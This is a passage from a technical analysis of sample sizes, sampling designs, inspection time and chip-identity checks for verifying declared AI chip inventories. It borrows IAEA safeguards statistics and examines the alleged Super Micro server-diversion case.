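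Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that deliberately reveals the selected chips to the operator. BIS would draw serial numbers from a registry and order the owners to ship those chips to a US embassy or similar office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had smuggled 1% of its chips abroad would need to bring back about three for every 300 requested before the deadline. A chip returned on time was therefore likely in the permitted country, but it may not have been in its declared rack, since a chip on loan to a data centre across town would also pass.

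### Keeping equipment still

Checking hundreds of chips in four halls takes time, and the operator can move equipment while the inspector works. When she picks chips from the list and looks for them on the floor, serial numbers limit what the operator gains by moving equipment, because a chip from hall A cannot stand in for a particular chip in hall B unless someone changes its label. Serial numbers do not give this protection when she picks chips from the floor and looks them up on the list. If she finishes hall A on Monday, staff could move the 250 undeclared trays from hall B to hall A overnight, and she has no plans to return there.

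Baker would post inspectors at room and building exits to examine whatever leaves, with video cameras as a backup. Tamper-evident seals on doors and racks would let a small team leave a hall overnight and see in the morning whether anyone had opened a door or rack. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on seals, and Baker notes that the IAEA verified 25,000 in 2019 and 2020.

An agreed freeze would take fewer resources. The operator would move no trays from the time it learns of the visit until the last check, but the chips would keep computing. Staff at the example facility replace a faulty chip a little more than once a day, so a three-day freeze would delay about four repairs, and an inspector could watch any urgent ones. At each chip, the inspector reads the serial number, takes a time-stamped photograph and marks the tray so that nobody can show her the same chip twice.

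The operator may still claim that a chip in the sample left the day before. Baker suggests a minimum holding period, which would require a chip to stay at a site for a set time after it arrives. The draft treaty's 14 days' notice would go further, since the inspector would already know of every legitimate departure. A chip that was absent without notice would then count as a defect, whatever the operator's explanation.

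## Sample sizes for pass-or-fail checks

The calculation for 300 random picks multiplied 0.99 by itself once per pick, as though each checked chip could be picked again. An inspector does not check the same chip twice on one visit, so each chip she finds in place raises the share of missing ones among the rest. With 300 picks from 100,000 chips, correcting for this only lowers the chance of finding none of the 1,000 missing chips from 4.90% to 4.88%. In a small storeroom, the correction can more than halve that chance.

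### The exact chance of finding nothing

Suppose a storeroom has ten chips on its list but two are missing, and an inspector checks three of the ten at random. The chance that the first chip is present is 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are present, so the chance for the second is 7/9, and for the third it is 6/8. Multiplying the three gives a 47% chance that she finds nothing wrong.

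For a list of N items with D defects and a sample of n, the same reasoning gives a product of n factors:

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × (N − D − 2)/(N − 2) × …

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric model. Burr et al. (2016) use it to calculate β for the IAEA's zero-acceptance plans, with an extra factor for defects that the measurement fails to detect. The product above leaves that factor out.

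The storeroom answer can also be worked out from the side of the missing chips. Three of the ten entries are in the sample, so the first missing chip escapes with probability 7/10. If it does, the second escapes with probability 6/9, and the product is again 47%. In general this gives D factors instead of n:

(1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1))

The second form is more useful for planning because its factors are nearly equal when D is small compared with N, which makes it easy to solve for n.

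### The IAEA's formula

The largest factor is the first, 1 − n/N. If the planner uses it in place of all the others, the product becomes (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula in the IAEA manual of 1982:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

In the manual's fuel plant, a diverter has to empty 75 of the 12,000 items to collect 1,500 kg. With β = 0.05, the inspector samples 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) ≈ 469.87 items, which she rounds up to 470.

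Using the largest factor throughout overstates the chance of a miss. The true β is never worse than the planned one, and the cost is a few unnecessary checks. The manual also gives a closer approximation, which amounts to using the middle factor instead of the first:

n = 0.5(1 − β^(1/D))(2N − D + 1)

For the fuel plant, this gives 469, which is also the exact answer. The manual recommends the closer version when D − 1 is not small relative to N, because the simple formula then oversamples. For the manual's store of 360 plutonium containers, the simple formula gives 48 and the closer one gives 46.

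Part of that excess comes from using a fractional number of containers. A diverter needs D = 21.33 containers of 0.375 kg to collect 8 kg, and the 1982 calculation used that figure without rounding. The current safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), rounds D up to the next whole number because 21 containers hold less than 8 kg. With D = 22, the simple formula gives a sample size of 46, and the exact model gives 45.

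Krieger and Burr, two IAEA staff members, tested the formula against the exact model during the agency's review of its statistical methods. They reported in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* (2016) that, in every case relevant to safeguards, the exact sample is either the same size as the formula's or smaller by one, two or three items. The gap is small because the simple formula exceeds the closer approximation by less than half the natural logarithm of 1/β, which is 1.2 items at 90% detection and 1.5 at 95%, before rounding. Krieger and Burr recommend the exact calculation where each check is expensive, but it would make little difference to an inspector already checking 300 chips.

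The approximation does more harm when it is used in reverse, to calculate the chance that a finished inspection missed the problem. Suppose 429 of the 1,000 spare chips in a storeroom were missing and the inspector checked seven. The simple formula gives a 4.9% chance that all seven checks found a chip in place, while the exact figure is 1.9%. The manual warns of this error and recommends the closer formula for calculating this probability, β. It also notes that detection is certain once the sample is larger than the number of good items. In this storeroom that takes 572 checks, because only 571 chips are present.

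### Sample sizes for the example facility

The table gives the exact number of chips to pick at random from the 100,000 on the list. The simple formula gives at most three more chips in any cell. One row uses 429 chips, the goal quantity for a training run of 10²⁵ operations over 90 days.

| Missing chips (D) | 50% detection | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,697 | 20,567 | 25,886 | 36,903 |
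| 100 | 691 | 2,276 | 2,950 | 4,499 |
| 429 | 162 | 535 | 695 | 1,066 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 229 | 298 | 458 |
| 5,000 | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |

A 95% chance of detection requires a sample of roughly 3N/D. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, and the multipliers for 50%, 90% and 99% are 0.7, 2.3 and 4.6. The formula gives 300 picks for 1,000 missing chips and 3,000 for 100, both close to the table. For ten missing chips it gives 30,000, which is too high because the formula ignores that each good chip picked leaves fewer good chips on the list. This matters when the sample covers about a quarter of the list.

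The rule also shows how many checks a fixed share of the chips and a fixed number of chips require as a site grows. These are the picks needed for 95% detection:

| Chips on site | 1% missing | 429 missing | 1,000 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 294 | 69 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 695 | 298 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 6,958 | 2,990 |

American nuclear laboratories base their sample sizes on a fixed share of defective items. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* (2015) describes the practice at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where staff confirm that the items in an inventory are present and that their seals are intact, then measure a random sample of those without seals. For the most sensitive category, the sample has to support 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the items are defective. That takes 63 items from an inventory of 100, but only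 99 from an inventory of 15,000 or ten million.

At small sites, a percentage goal can work out to a fraction of a defect. Wendelberger's example is a group of 78 items, where 3% is 2.34. He treats the group as having two defects 66% of the time and three defects 34% of the time, which gives a sample of 58. Putting 2.34 directly into the exact formula with mathematical software gives 56, which he considers too small. If negotiators read "3%" as three items, 49 checks are enough, but if they are worried about two, they need 61. In a later paper of the same title, Wendelberger (2022) warned that common approximations can produce samples that are too small as well as too large. A rule for chips can avoid the problem of fractions by stating the goal quantity as a whole number for each site.

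### Losses spread across halls

An inspector who divides the site into strata has to decide how large a loss to plan for in each one. The IAEA method already applied to runs split across sites plans for the whole goal quantity in each place. With a goal quantity of 1,000 chips and four halls, this takes 75 picks per hall and gives 95% detection however the operator divides the loss. Planning for a loss of 250 chips per hall instead would take 298 picks in each, or 1,192 in all.

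Suppose the operator takes the goal quantity from several halls, with a fraction f coming from one of them. If the whole quantity were missing from that hall, the chance of finding nothing there would be β. With only the fraction f missing, it is β^f. The chance of finding nothing in any hall is the product of these terms. Multiplying powers of β adds their exponents, and the fractions add up to 1, so the product is β.

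This is how one of the manual's three divisions of 1,500 kg of uranium among seven strata works out:

| Stratum | Items | kg per item | Sample | kg taken | Chance of finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 20 | 470 | 600 | 30% |
| 2 | 47,760 | 5 | 475 | 600 | 30% |
| 3 | 2,770 | 0.4332 | 3 | 120 | 74% |
| 4 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 80 | 85% |
| 5 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
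| 7 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 100 | 78% |

The diverter takes 40% of the goal from stratum 1, so the inspector has a 0.05^0.4, or 30%, chance of missing the loss there. The inspector's chance of detection is no better than 70% in any single stratum, but the chance of finding nothing in all of them is 4.4%. This is below 5% because each sample was rounded up. Similarly, if the operator of the example facility takes 250 chips from each of the four halls, the inspector has a 47% chance of missing the loss in each hall but a 4.9% chance of missing it in all four.

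Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, considered it valuable that detection depends on the total amount falsified and not on its distribution, and kept this property when deriving smaller samples for one type of measurement. An inspector can lose it by making her samples too small. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a pond with 217 fuel assemblies containing 1.5 kg of plutonium each and 297 containing 3 kg each. It uses the exact model to find the smallest samples that would detect the loss of 8 kg from either class with 90% probability. If a diverter took 2 kg from the first class and 6 kg from the second, these samples would detect the loss with only 88.1% probability. Adding seven measurements in each class restored 90% for every split of the 8 kg into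 whole kilograms, but the probability for a split of 4.5 and 3.5 kg was still 89.8%.

The shortfall is much smaller in a large AI facility. The exact model allows 74 picks per hall instead of 75, which lowers the probability of detection to 94.9% if the operator takes 250 chips from each hall. This saves only four checks, so an inspector with several strata should keep the simple formula.

The manual compares its method with a game-theoretic one, in which the diverter chooses which items to falsify to maximize the chance of escaping detection, and the inspector chooses sample sizes to keep that maximum chance as low as possible. The solution divides the sample among the strata in proportion to the material each holds. For the two largest strata in the example, it gives 479 and 477 items, compared with 470 and 475 from the simple formula. The manual shows that the two methods are equivalent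 for practical purposes, since 1 − β^(1/D) is close to ln(1/β)/D when D is large.

It also finds that the cost of a check does not affect the sample size once the goal amount and β are fixed, even if some strata cost more to inspect than others. An inspector who samples fewer chips from a hall because its trays are slow to open makes the same mistake as one who skips the hall.

### Repeat visits

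The chances of missing a loss also multiply across visits, so three visits with fresh samples and a 63% chance of detection each give a 95% chance overall. For a loss of 429 chips, each visit takes about 232 checks, so the three visits together take about as many as a single visit with 695. Spreading the checks requires extra travel, but the inspector will probably find the loss on the first visit instead of at the end.

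The IAEA glossary lists common verification levels of 20%, 50% and 90%. At 20% per visit, it takes 14 visits to reach a 95% chance of detection, and at 50% it takes five. The glossary notes that a plan made for 90% may achieve less, because the level reflects only how items are chosen, not how accurate the check is. Repeat visits can make up for a small sample but not for a weak check, because an imitation chip good enough to pass in January will probably pass again in February.

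The multiplication fails when the violation ends between visits. For evidence that disappears, the glossary bases the chance of detection on how often inspectors look and how long the evidence lasts. The table assumes a run of 10²⁵ operations that an inspector can see only while it lasts, and three visits on random, unannounced days in a 90-day period, with 232 picks each time:

| Length of run | Chips used | Chance of detection |
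|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 429 | 95% |
| 30 days | 1,286 | 68% |
| 10 days | 3,858 | 30% |
| A little over 9 hours | 100,000 | 1% |

In all four cases, the inspector's sample would include about three offending chips on average. With the longest run, these would be spread over the three visits. With the shortest, she would almost never come on the right day, but if she did, she would find hundreds of offending chips at once.

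Inspectors are more likely to detect short runs if they visit more often and make fewer picks each time. Thirty visits of 23 picks need about as many checks as three visits of 232, but they raise the chance of detecting the 10-day run from 30% to 87%. The dates have to be unpredictable, because if inspectors came on the first of every month, an operator could start a 10-day run on the second and finish it before the next visit.

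The IAEA faces a similar problem with material that moves, and the glossary describes two ways it responds. At fuel fabrication plants, operators submit declarations in near real time, and inspectors come on random dates at short notice to check them. The agency also inspects several facilities simultaneously, to catch operators who lend each other material so that inspectors count it twice. Simultaneous inspections of AI facilities would stop an operator from returning missing chips to one site for its inspection and then sending them on to the next. They would not help detect a forbidden run that leaves every chip in its rack. To detect such a run, inspectors need evidence that remains afterward, such as logs.

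Each visit's sample also has to be independent of the others. If the inspector checks the same 232 chips on all three visits, she has a 63% chance of detecting a loss of 429 chips, not 95%, because the later visits add no new information. Skipping chips that have already passed is also risky, because an operator who knows that a chip inspected in January will not be checked again can sell it in February. The inspector should therefore draw each sample from the complete list, even though a few chips will come up twice.

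### Sites that mix old and new chips

Calculating D by dividing the goal amount by the average amount per item assumes that every item in a stratum is equally useful to a diverter. A diverter would prefer the items that contain the largest amounts and would need fewer than D of them. With fewer defects on the list, the inspector is less likely to detect the diversion than she planned.

IAEA staff have studied unequal item weights more than once. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) treats the assumption of equal weights as generally invalid to some extent. It derives adjusted sample sizes for a particular diversion strategy, first for weights that cluster tightly around a few values and then for more general patterns. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017)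 lets the mass of each item vary at random, as it does in production, and assumes that the diverter empties as few items as possible to obtain a significant quantity. The number of defects and the sample size needed then also vary at random, so the paper evaluates the average sample size, as a measure of cost, and the average chance of selecting a defect, as a measure of effectiveness.

Chips resemble Jaech and Donoho's simplest case. Computing power is practically the same for chips of one model but can differ severalfold between models. Suppose half of the example facility's chips were H100s and half were the newer model, assumed to be three times as fast. A run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days needs 1,286 H100s or 429 newer chips. The average chip at this site has the computing power of two H100s, so the average-based method gives D = 643 and a sample of 464 from the whole list.

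An operator with any sense would take the 429 newer chips. The sample of 464 has only an 86% chance of including one of those, although the inspector planned for 95%. If she samples each model separately and plans for the full goal quantity in both, she needs 117 of the older chips and 348 of the newer ones:

| Plan | Older chips checked | Newer chips checked | Detection if the operator takes older chips | Detection if it takes newer chips |
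|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list, average chip | about 232 | about 232 | 99.8% | 86% |
| One list, all treated as newer | about 348 | about 348 | 99.99% | 95% |
| Separate samples | 117 | 348 | 95% | 95% |

The separate samples add up to 465 chips, one more than the flawed plan, and give the intended protection. They also protect against an operator that takes some chips of each type, by the same argument as for the four halls. Sampling from a single list and treating every chip as newer is also safe, but it needs 695 checks, about 50% more. It may still be the sensible choice when the inspector does not trust the operator's record of which chips are newer.

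Sampling older chips less heavily gives the operator a reason to misstate the model. It could list 429 newer chips as H100s and then remove them. The missing chips would then be counted in the older stratum, where a sample of 117 has only a 64% chance of including one. Checking the list against the manufacturer's records before the visit closes this loophole, provided the check covers the model as well as the serial number.

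## Sampling by chip or by rack, and the time it takes

A random sample of 300 chips is spread over about 270 of the example facility's 1,389 racks. At nearly every one, someone has to unlock the door and slide out a tray so that the inspector can look at a single chip. She could instead open four racks, check all 288 chips inside and finish much sooner. The operator would probably prefer this too, because it would interrupt work in four racks instead of 270.

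### Whole racks or single chips

Statisticians call the four-rack plan cluster sampling. The inspector divides the chips into groups, draws some groups at random and checks every chip in them. In two-stage sampling, she draws the groups and then draws a few chips from each, such as ten from each of 30 racks.

How well these plans work depends on which chips the operator took. If it took one chip from each of 1,000 racks, a rack picked at random has a 72% chance of missing a chip. The chance that three such racks are all complete is 389/1,389 × 388/1,388 × 387/1,387, or 2.2%. Checking every chip in three racks, 216 chips in all, therefore detects the loss 98% of the time, more often than checking 300 chips picked at random.

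But the operator could also sell 14 full racks, which hold 1,008 chips, and replace them with lookalikes that seem real until a technician slides out a tray. Inspectors who fully checked three racks would then have a 3% chance of finding at least one of the 14. The sample-size formula also works for racks, and with 14 fakes among 1,389 racks, it gives a sample of 267 racks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

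The 300 random chips also give a 95% chance of catching the sale of whole racks, because each pick has a 1% chance of landing in a missing rack. Once the inspector finds one genuine chip in a rack, she knows the operator didn't sell the whole rack, so she doesn't need to check the other 71 for that. Checking every chip in 267 racks would take 19,224 checks. The extra checks would let her catch much smaller scattered losses, down to 14 chips from 14 different racks, but they would not improve her chance of catching the sale of whole racks.

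The table compares four plans of about the same size. The second takes one chip from each of ten trays in every rack visited.

| Plan | One chip gone from each of 1,000 racks | One tray gone from each of 250 racks | 14 whole racks gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 racks, all 288 chips | 99% | 55% | 4% |
| 30 racks, 10 chips in each | 96% | 96% | 26% |
| 300 racks, 1 chip in each | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| 300 chips at random | 95% | 95% | 95% |

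*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the IAEA likewise calculates detection probability over a range of diversion scenarios. For chips, the inspector should judge a plan by its lowest detection probability across the columns, which is 4% for the four-rack plan.

That column is also probably the most likely, because a buyer can install a complete rack and switch it on, while a loose chip still needs a tray, cooling and a network. Bloomberg journalists traced a whole smuggled GB300 rack to a Chinese data centre.

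The inspector needs to visit many more racks when the goal quantity is smaller. Six racks hold the 429 chips needed for a run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of six racks, the inspector needs to visit 545 racks. Sampling by chip takes 695 random chips for the same goal, and those chips are spread over about 548 racks, or 39% of the site.

### How much precision clustering loses

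Survey textbooks measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of chips checked in each rack, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike two chips in the same rack tend to be. Dividing the total number of chips checked by the design effect gives the size of the random sample that would be equally precise.

If whole racks go missing, the chips in each rack are either all present or all missing, so ρ is 1 and the design effect for fully checked racks is 72. The 288 chips in four racks are then equivalent to only four random picks. If one tray is missing from each of 250 racks, ρ is about 0.033 and the design effect is 3.3, so the 288 chips are equivalent to about 87 random picks. That many picks would have a 58% chance of finding a gap, close to the exact 55% in the table. The two figures differ because the formula describes the precision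 of an estimated share, not the chance of finding at least one defect.

When the operator takes one chip per rack, ρ falls slightly below zero, because a missing chip guarantees that the other chips in its rack are present. The design effect drops below 1, which is why three full racks do better than 300 random chips.

In an ordinary survey, ρ describes how people or objects happen to group together, and the planner can estimate it from earlier surveys. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), from the International Plant Protection Convention, which sets standards for checking traded plants for pests, includes a separate calculation for pests that clump together. It uses a distribution that lets the infested share vary from one part of a shipment to another. Unlike pests, an operator can read the agreement and then choose which chips to remove, so the inspector should plan for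 ρ = 1 and check one chip per rack.

### A quick look at every rack

Walking past a rack takes much less time than opening it, so the inspector can look at all 1,389. She can see whether each rack is there and, through its door, whether any of its 18 tray slots are empty and whether the equipment seems to be running. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count every chip on site, and counting trays is the closest an inspector can come to that without opening a rack.

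An inspector on such a walk would almost certainly find 14 empty rack spaces or 250 empty slots, so an operator who expects the walk has to fill the gaps with convincing dummies. The inspector would also discover 14 undeclared racks in the declared halls, because the count would be 1,403 racks instead of 1,389.

Inspectors of spent reactor fuel, which is stored in ponds, also have to combine quick checks with slow ones. Krieger and colleagues compared three instruments for checking assemblies, the bundles of rods that hold the fuel. The simplest is a viewer that picks up the faint light irradiated fuel gives off under water. An experienced inspector needs three seconds per assembly with it, but can recognise tampering only if every rod is missing. A digital version takes one to two minutes per assembly and can detect the removal of 30% or more of the rods. A gamma-ray scanner can detect a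 single missing rod, but takes seven minutes, including two to move the assembly into place.

For a pond of 2,500 assemblies and a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, their best plan uses the simple viewer on 172 assemblies, the digital viewer on 543 and the scanner on 379. An experienced inspector would need about 53 hours of measuring time, which they call unrealistic. Accepting a 50% chance cuts the time to 17 hours.

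They also calculated the chance of detection when the inspector relies on the quick instrument. If she checks 20 of a pond's 2,000 assemblies with the scanner and the rest with the simple viewer, the chance is about 3%, because a diverter who leaves one rod in each assembly will get past the viewer.

The same weakness would affect an inspector who looked at every rack but slid out only 20 randomly chosen trays. If the operator had sold 14 racks and left convincing dummies in their place, she would have an 18% chance of finding one. She should therefore set the number of slow checks first and then add the quick ones, as Krieger and colleagues do.

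Once an operator has moved spent fuel from a pond into dry storage casks, inspectors can hardly reach it, so the IAEA requires a check with a high detection probability before the transfer. An inspector could likewise examine chips while technicians are filling a new rack, then seal the rack. On later visits, the inspector would mostly need to check the seal, although the operator would have to break it for each repair.

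Chips differ from fuel assemblies in how easily inspectors can reach them. Each assembly has to go into the scanner separately, and the measurements depend on the machine that handles the fuel. In a data centre, opening one rack door gives access to 72 chips, and several teams can work in different halls at once. This makes cluster sampling more tempting, but it also lets the inspectorate shorten a long visit by sending more people.

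### Estimating the hours

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed the mail-in checks that Avellar and Grunewald later took up. It estimates that staff would need under 10 minutes to check each chip's identity and look for tampering. This is the only published figure in the table below, and the other times are assumptions.

| Task | Time each | Basis | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
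| Walk past a rack and look in | 30 seconds | Assumption | 1,389 racks | 12 |
| Reach and open a chosen rack | 5 minutes | Assumption | 270 racks | 23 |
| Slide out a tray, read the chip labels, put it back | 20 minutes | Assumption | 299 trays | 100 |
| Remove a chip from its tray | 60 minutes | Assumption | 30 chips | 30 |
| Examine a removed chip | 10 minutes | CNAS | 30 chips | 5 |

The total is about 169 hours for one inspector working with one of the operator's technicians. At six hours of checking a day, that is 28 working days, or seven if four inspectors each cover one hall. The total depends mostly on how long it takes to slide out each tray. If that took 40 minutes instead of 20, the total would rise to about 269 hours.

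This covers only items picked from the list and checked on the floor. A second sample of 300, picked on the floor and checked against the list, adds about 122 hours for racks and trays and brings the total to 49 inspector-days. To finish within a three-day freeze on moving equipment, the inspectorate would need to send 17 people. By comparison, Baker cites figures of up to 140 inspector-days for a full inventory check at a large nuclear plant.

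With these times, clustering saves the inspector surprisingly little. The plan with ten chips in each of 30 racks needs about 103 hours for racks and trays, compared with 122 for the random sample. It saves 16% of that time, while the chance of catching the sale of whole racks falls from 95% to 26%. Textbooks give a formula for the number of checks per rack that makes the best use of an inspector's time:

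m = √((time to reach a rack ÷ time per check) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With 5 minutes to reach a rack, 20 minutes per check and ρ = 0.1, the optimal number of chips to check per rack is 1.5. If escorts and paperwork increased the time to reach a rack to 30 minutes, it would be almost 4. At ρ = 1 it is zero, which in practice means checking one chip per rack.

Once a tray is out, reading the labels of all four chips takes little longer than reading one. If the operator has removed chips one at a time, opening 75 trays and reading all four labels in each gives a 95% chance of detection. But if it has taken 250 whole trays, the inspector has to open 297 for the same chance. She should therefore read all four labels but not open fewer trays because of it.

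Clustering would save the operator much more. All 72 chips in a rack can work on one job, so removing a tray may interrupt the whole rack. If each opened rack lost a day, the operator would lose 19,440 chip-days with the random sample and 288 with the four-rack plan. In a rough calculation of inspection costs, Baker assumes that examining one chip idles 100 chips for a day. At that rate, 300 checks would idle chips for 30,000 chip-days, or 30% of the example facility's output for one day. He also assumes that the average nuclear facility loses two days of production a year to inspections. The example facility would lose that much after six or seven visits, so an operator facing monthly visits could fairly complain.

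Video walkthroughs would reduce travel, which would help both sides. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method in which the operator's staff carry a camera through the halls while an auditor tells them where to go and which racks to open. The auditor adds unexpected requests, such as holding up a code, to make a prerecorded or AI-generated feed harder to use. They rate this method as less effective than a visit because staff can still stage what the camera shows. It would suit the quick look at every rack better than the search for dummies, and it would not shorten the 100 hours of sliding out trays.

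When owners mail chips in, the inspector has no reason to cluster the sample by choosing neighbouring chips, because the inspector never travels to the site. CNAS estimated in 2023 that this would cost about $200 per chip. It assumed staff could swap each chip on its own, but four chips share a tray in newer racks, so an owner might have to take a whole tray out of service to send one.

### How often to visit

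The hours for one visit do not determine how many visits a country's chips need. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. The estimate comes from *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or roughly 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. Grunewald treats this as an upper bound because auditors would have a reason to find cheaper methods.

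Each of the 70 inspections is a visit to a site, where an auditor would count the servers and pick a few at random for closer inspection.

A 95% chance of noticing a missing chip within six months requires about a 39% chance each month that someone visits the chip's site and notices the loss. If every visit exposed the loss and all sites were the same size, 70 visits a month would cover about 178 sites of 5,600 chips each, or about a million chips. If ten facilities the size of the example held those chips, about four visits a month would be enough. The number of visits depends mainly on how many sites hold the chips.

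Counting servers will not reveal a dummy chip, so the chance of detection also depends on how many chips the auditor examines. Suppose the example facility has replaced 1,000 of its chips with dummies, and an auditor has a 39% chance of visiting each month. The chance of detection within six months is 94% if the auditor examines 300 random chips per visit, but 21% if the auditor examines only ten.

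The estimated budget, about $3,000 per visit, would also not pay for 300 checks at a site this large. CNAS assumes that a US government inspector costs $300,000 a year, so $3,000 buys about two days of one person's time. That may be enough to count the servers at a small site and open a few. At the same rate, the 28 inspector-days for the example facility would cost about $38,000, a tiny fraction of the roughly $5 billion that 100,000 chips cost at the price implied by Grunewald's percentage.

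The shortage of inspectors is more serious. BIS carries out about 1,500 checks a year on buyers of all the goods it controls, and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Covering one million chips at Grunewald's rate would take 840 visits a year. The proposal therefore has importers hire private auditors, whom BIS would accredit and could penalise for failing to carry out their audit plans. These firms would compete partly on price, so they would have a strong incentive to open as few racks as possible. BIS would approve each plan in advance, and could require it to include a minimum number of racks per visit.

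## Checking that a sampled chip is genuine and runs the declared firmware

The sample sizes so far assume that an inspector who reaches a defective chip always recognises it. With an imperfect check, each pick exposes a defect with probability q × f, where f is the share of defective chips on the list and q is the identification probability. The sample then has to be

n = ln β / ln(1 − qf), rounded up

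For a 95% chance of detection at the example facility, this gives:

| Identification probability (q) | Picks if 1,000 chips are fakes | Picks if 429 chips are fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 697 |
| 0.5 | 598 | 1,396 |
| 0.1 | about 3,000 | about 7,000 |
| 0.01 | about 30,000 | about 70,000 |
| 0 | no sample is large enough | no sample is large enough |

The figures in the top row are slightly higher than the exact values of 298 and 695 because the formula allows the same chip to be picked twice, which the inspector never does.

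If the goal quantity is small, a weak check can fail even when the inspector examines every chip. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs 43 chips for 90 days. If the operator has sold 43 chips and left fakes in their slots, and the check detects one fake in 20, an inspector who examines all 100,000 chips has an 11% chance of finding none of the fakes.

The formula also assumes that the check succeeds or fails independently on each fake. That is reasonable for a tired inspector who overlooks half of the crooked stickers, but wrong for a fake that the check cannot recognise at all. Suppose the operator's fakes are all alike, and there is a 50% chance that they can fool the inspector's instrument. Then 598 picks give a detection probability of 50% rather than 95%, and 5,000 picks would do no better. The inspector needs a different check to catch that kind of fake.

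An inspectorate could estimate q, the probability that its staff detect a fake chip they examine, by hiding its own fakes among genuine chips and counting how many the staff find. If they found all 20 fakes in a trial, the inspectorate could say with 95% confidence that q was at least 0.86 for fakes of that kind. The operator's fakes may be harder to detect, in which case q would be lower.

### The Super Micro case

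A US criminal case is an example of a check with q close to zero. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send restricted Nvidia servers to China. The account below consists of the prosecutors' allegations, as set out in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

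A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. A logistics firm repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. To satisfy compliance staff at the manufacturer, Super Micro, the defendants and their associates set out thousands of non-working physical replicas, including at a rented warehouse that Super Micro audited in August 2025.

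Some of the same replicas were then used for a US Commerce Department inspection. Beforehand, one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker unpacked replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back into the manufacturer's boxes. Warehouse surveillance cameras recorded them. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment, dates this inspection to December 2025. It adds that another defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

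An inspector who compared stickers with a list would have passed every one of those replicas, however many she checked. If every server in the warehouse was a replica, switching on a single one would have exposed the scheme. Even if a careful look at the stickers caught only one replica in 20, checking 59 boxes would have given her a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, and the former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Gerut, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5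 billion smuggling scheme*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant, and says that a board-led investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme.

### From the label to the laboratory

Inspectors can choose among several identity checks. The harder a check is to fool, the more it generally costs.

Reading a chip's printed label takes seconds once a technician has slid out the tray. This check reveals empty slots, chips in the wrong rack and clerical errors. It is nearly useless against a replica with the right sticker, although Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors examine the stickers for signs that someone has moved them.

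An inspector can **read the serial number from the running chip**. A replica that doesn't work can't report a number, so this check would have had a q of 1 against the servers in the Super Micro case. It is weaker against a cheaper chip that does work, because the number reaches the inspector through the operator's computer, and the operator could alter the software to display the number on the list.

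The inspector's software sends the chip a long random number, and the chip returns a signed attestation report that includes it. If the numbers match, the chip signed the report after the inspector's request, so the operator cannot replay an old one. *GPU Claims*, Nvidia's list of the fields in its attestation output, includes the result of this check.

The signature is trustworthy only if its key belongs to a genuine chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's protected computing mode, describes how a verifier checks this. Nvidia vouches for the chip's identity through a chain of five certificates, each signed by the next. The chip supplies two, and the driver software on the operator's machine supplies the other three. Because an operator could tamper with the driver, the verifier replaces the last certificate with its own copy. It also checks with an Nvidia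 service whether any certificate has been revoked. The inspector should run the verification on her own computer, since a screen in the operator's control room could show "success" for every chip. She would also need the manufacturer's records to match each chip's key to a serial number on the sampling list.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming by attestation of a powered-on chip. Nvidia publishes reference data for its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, so attestation is possible on some older chips as well as on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

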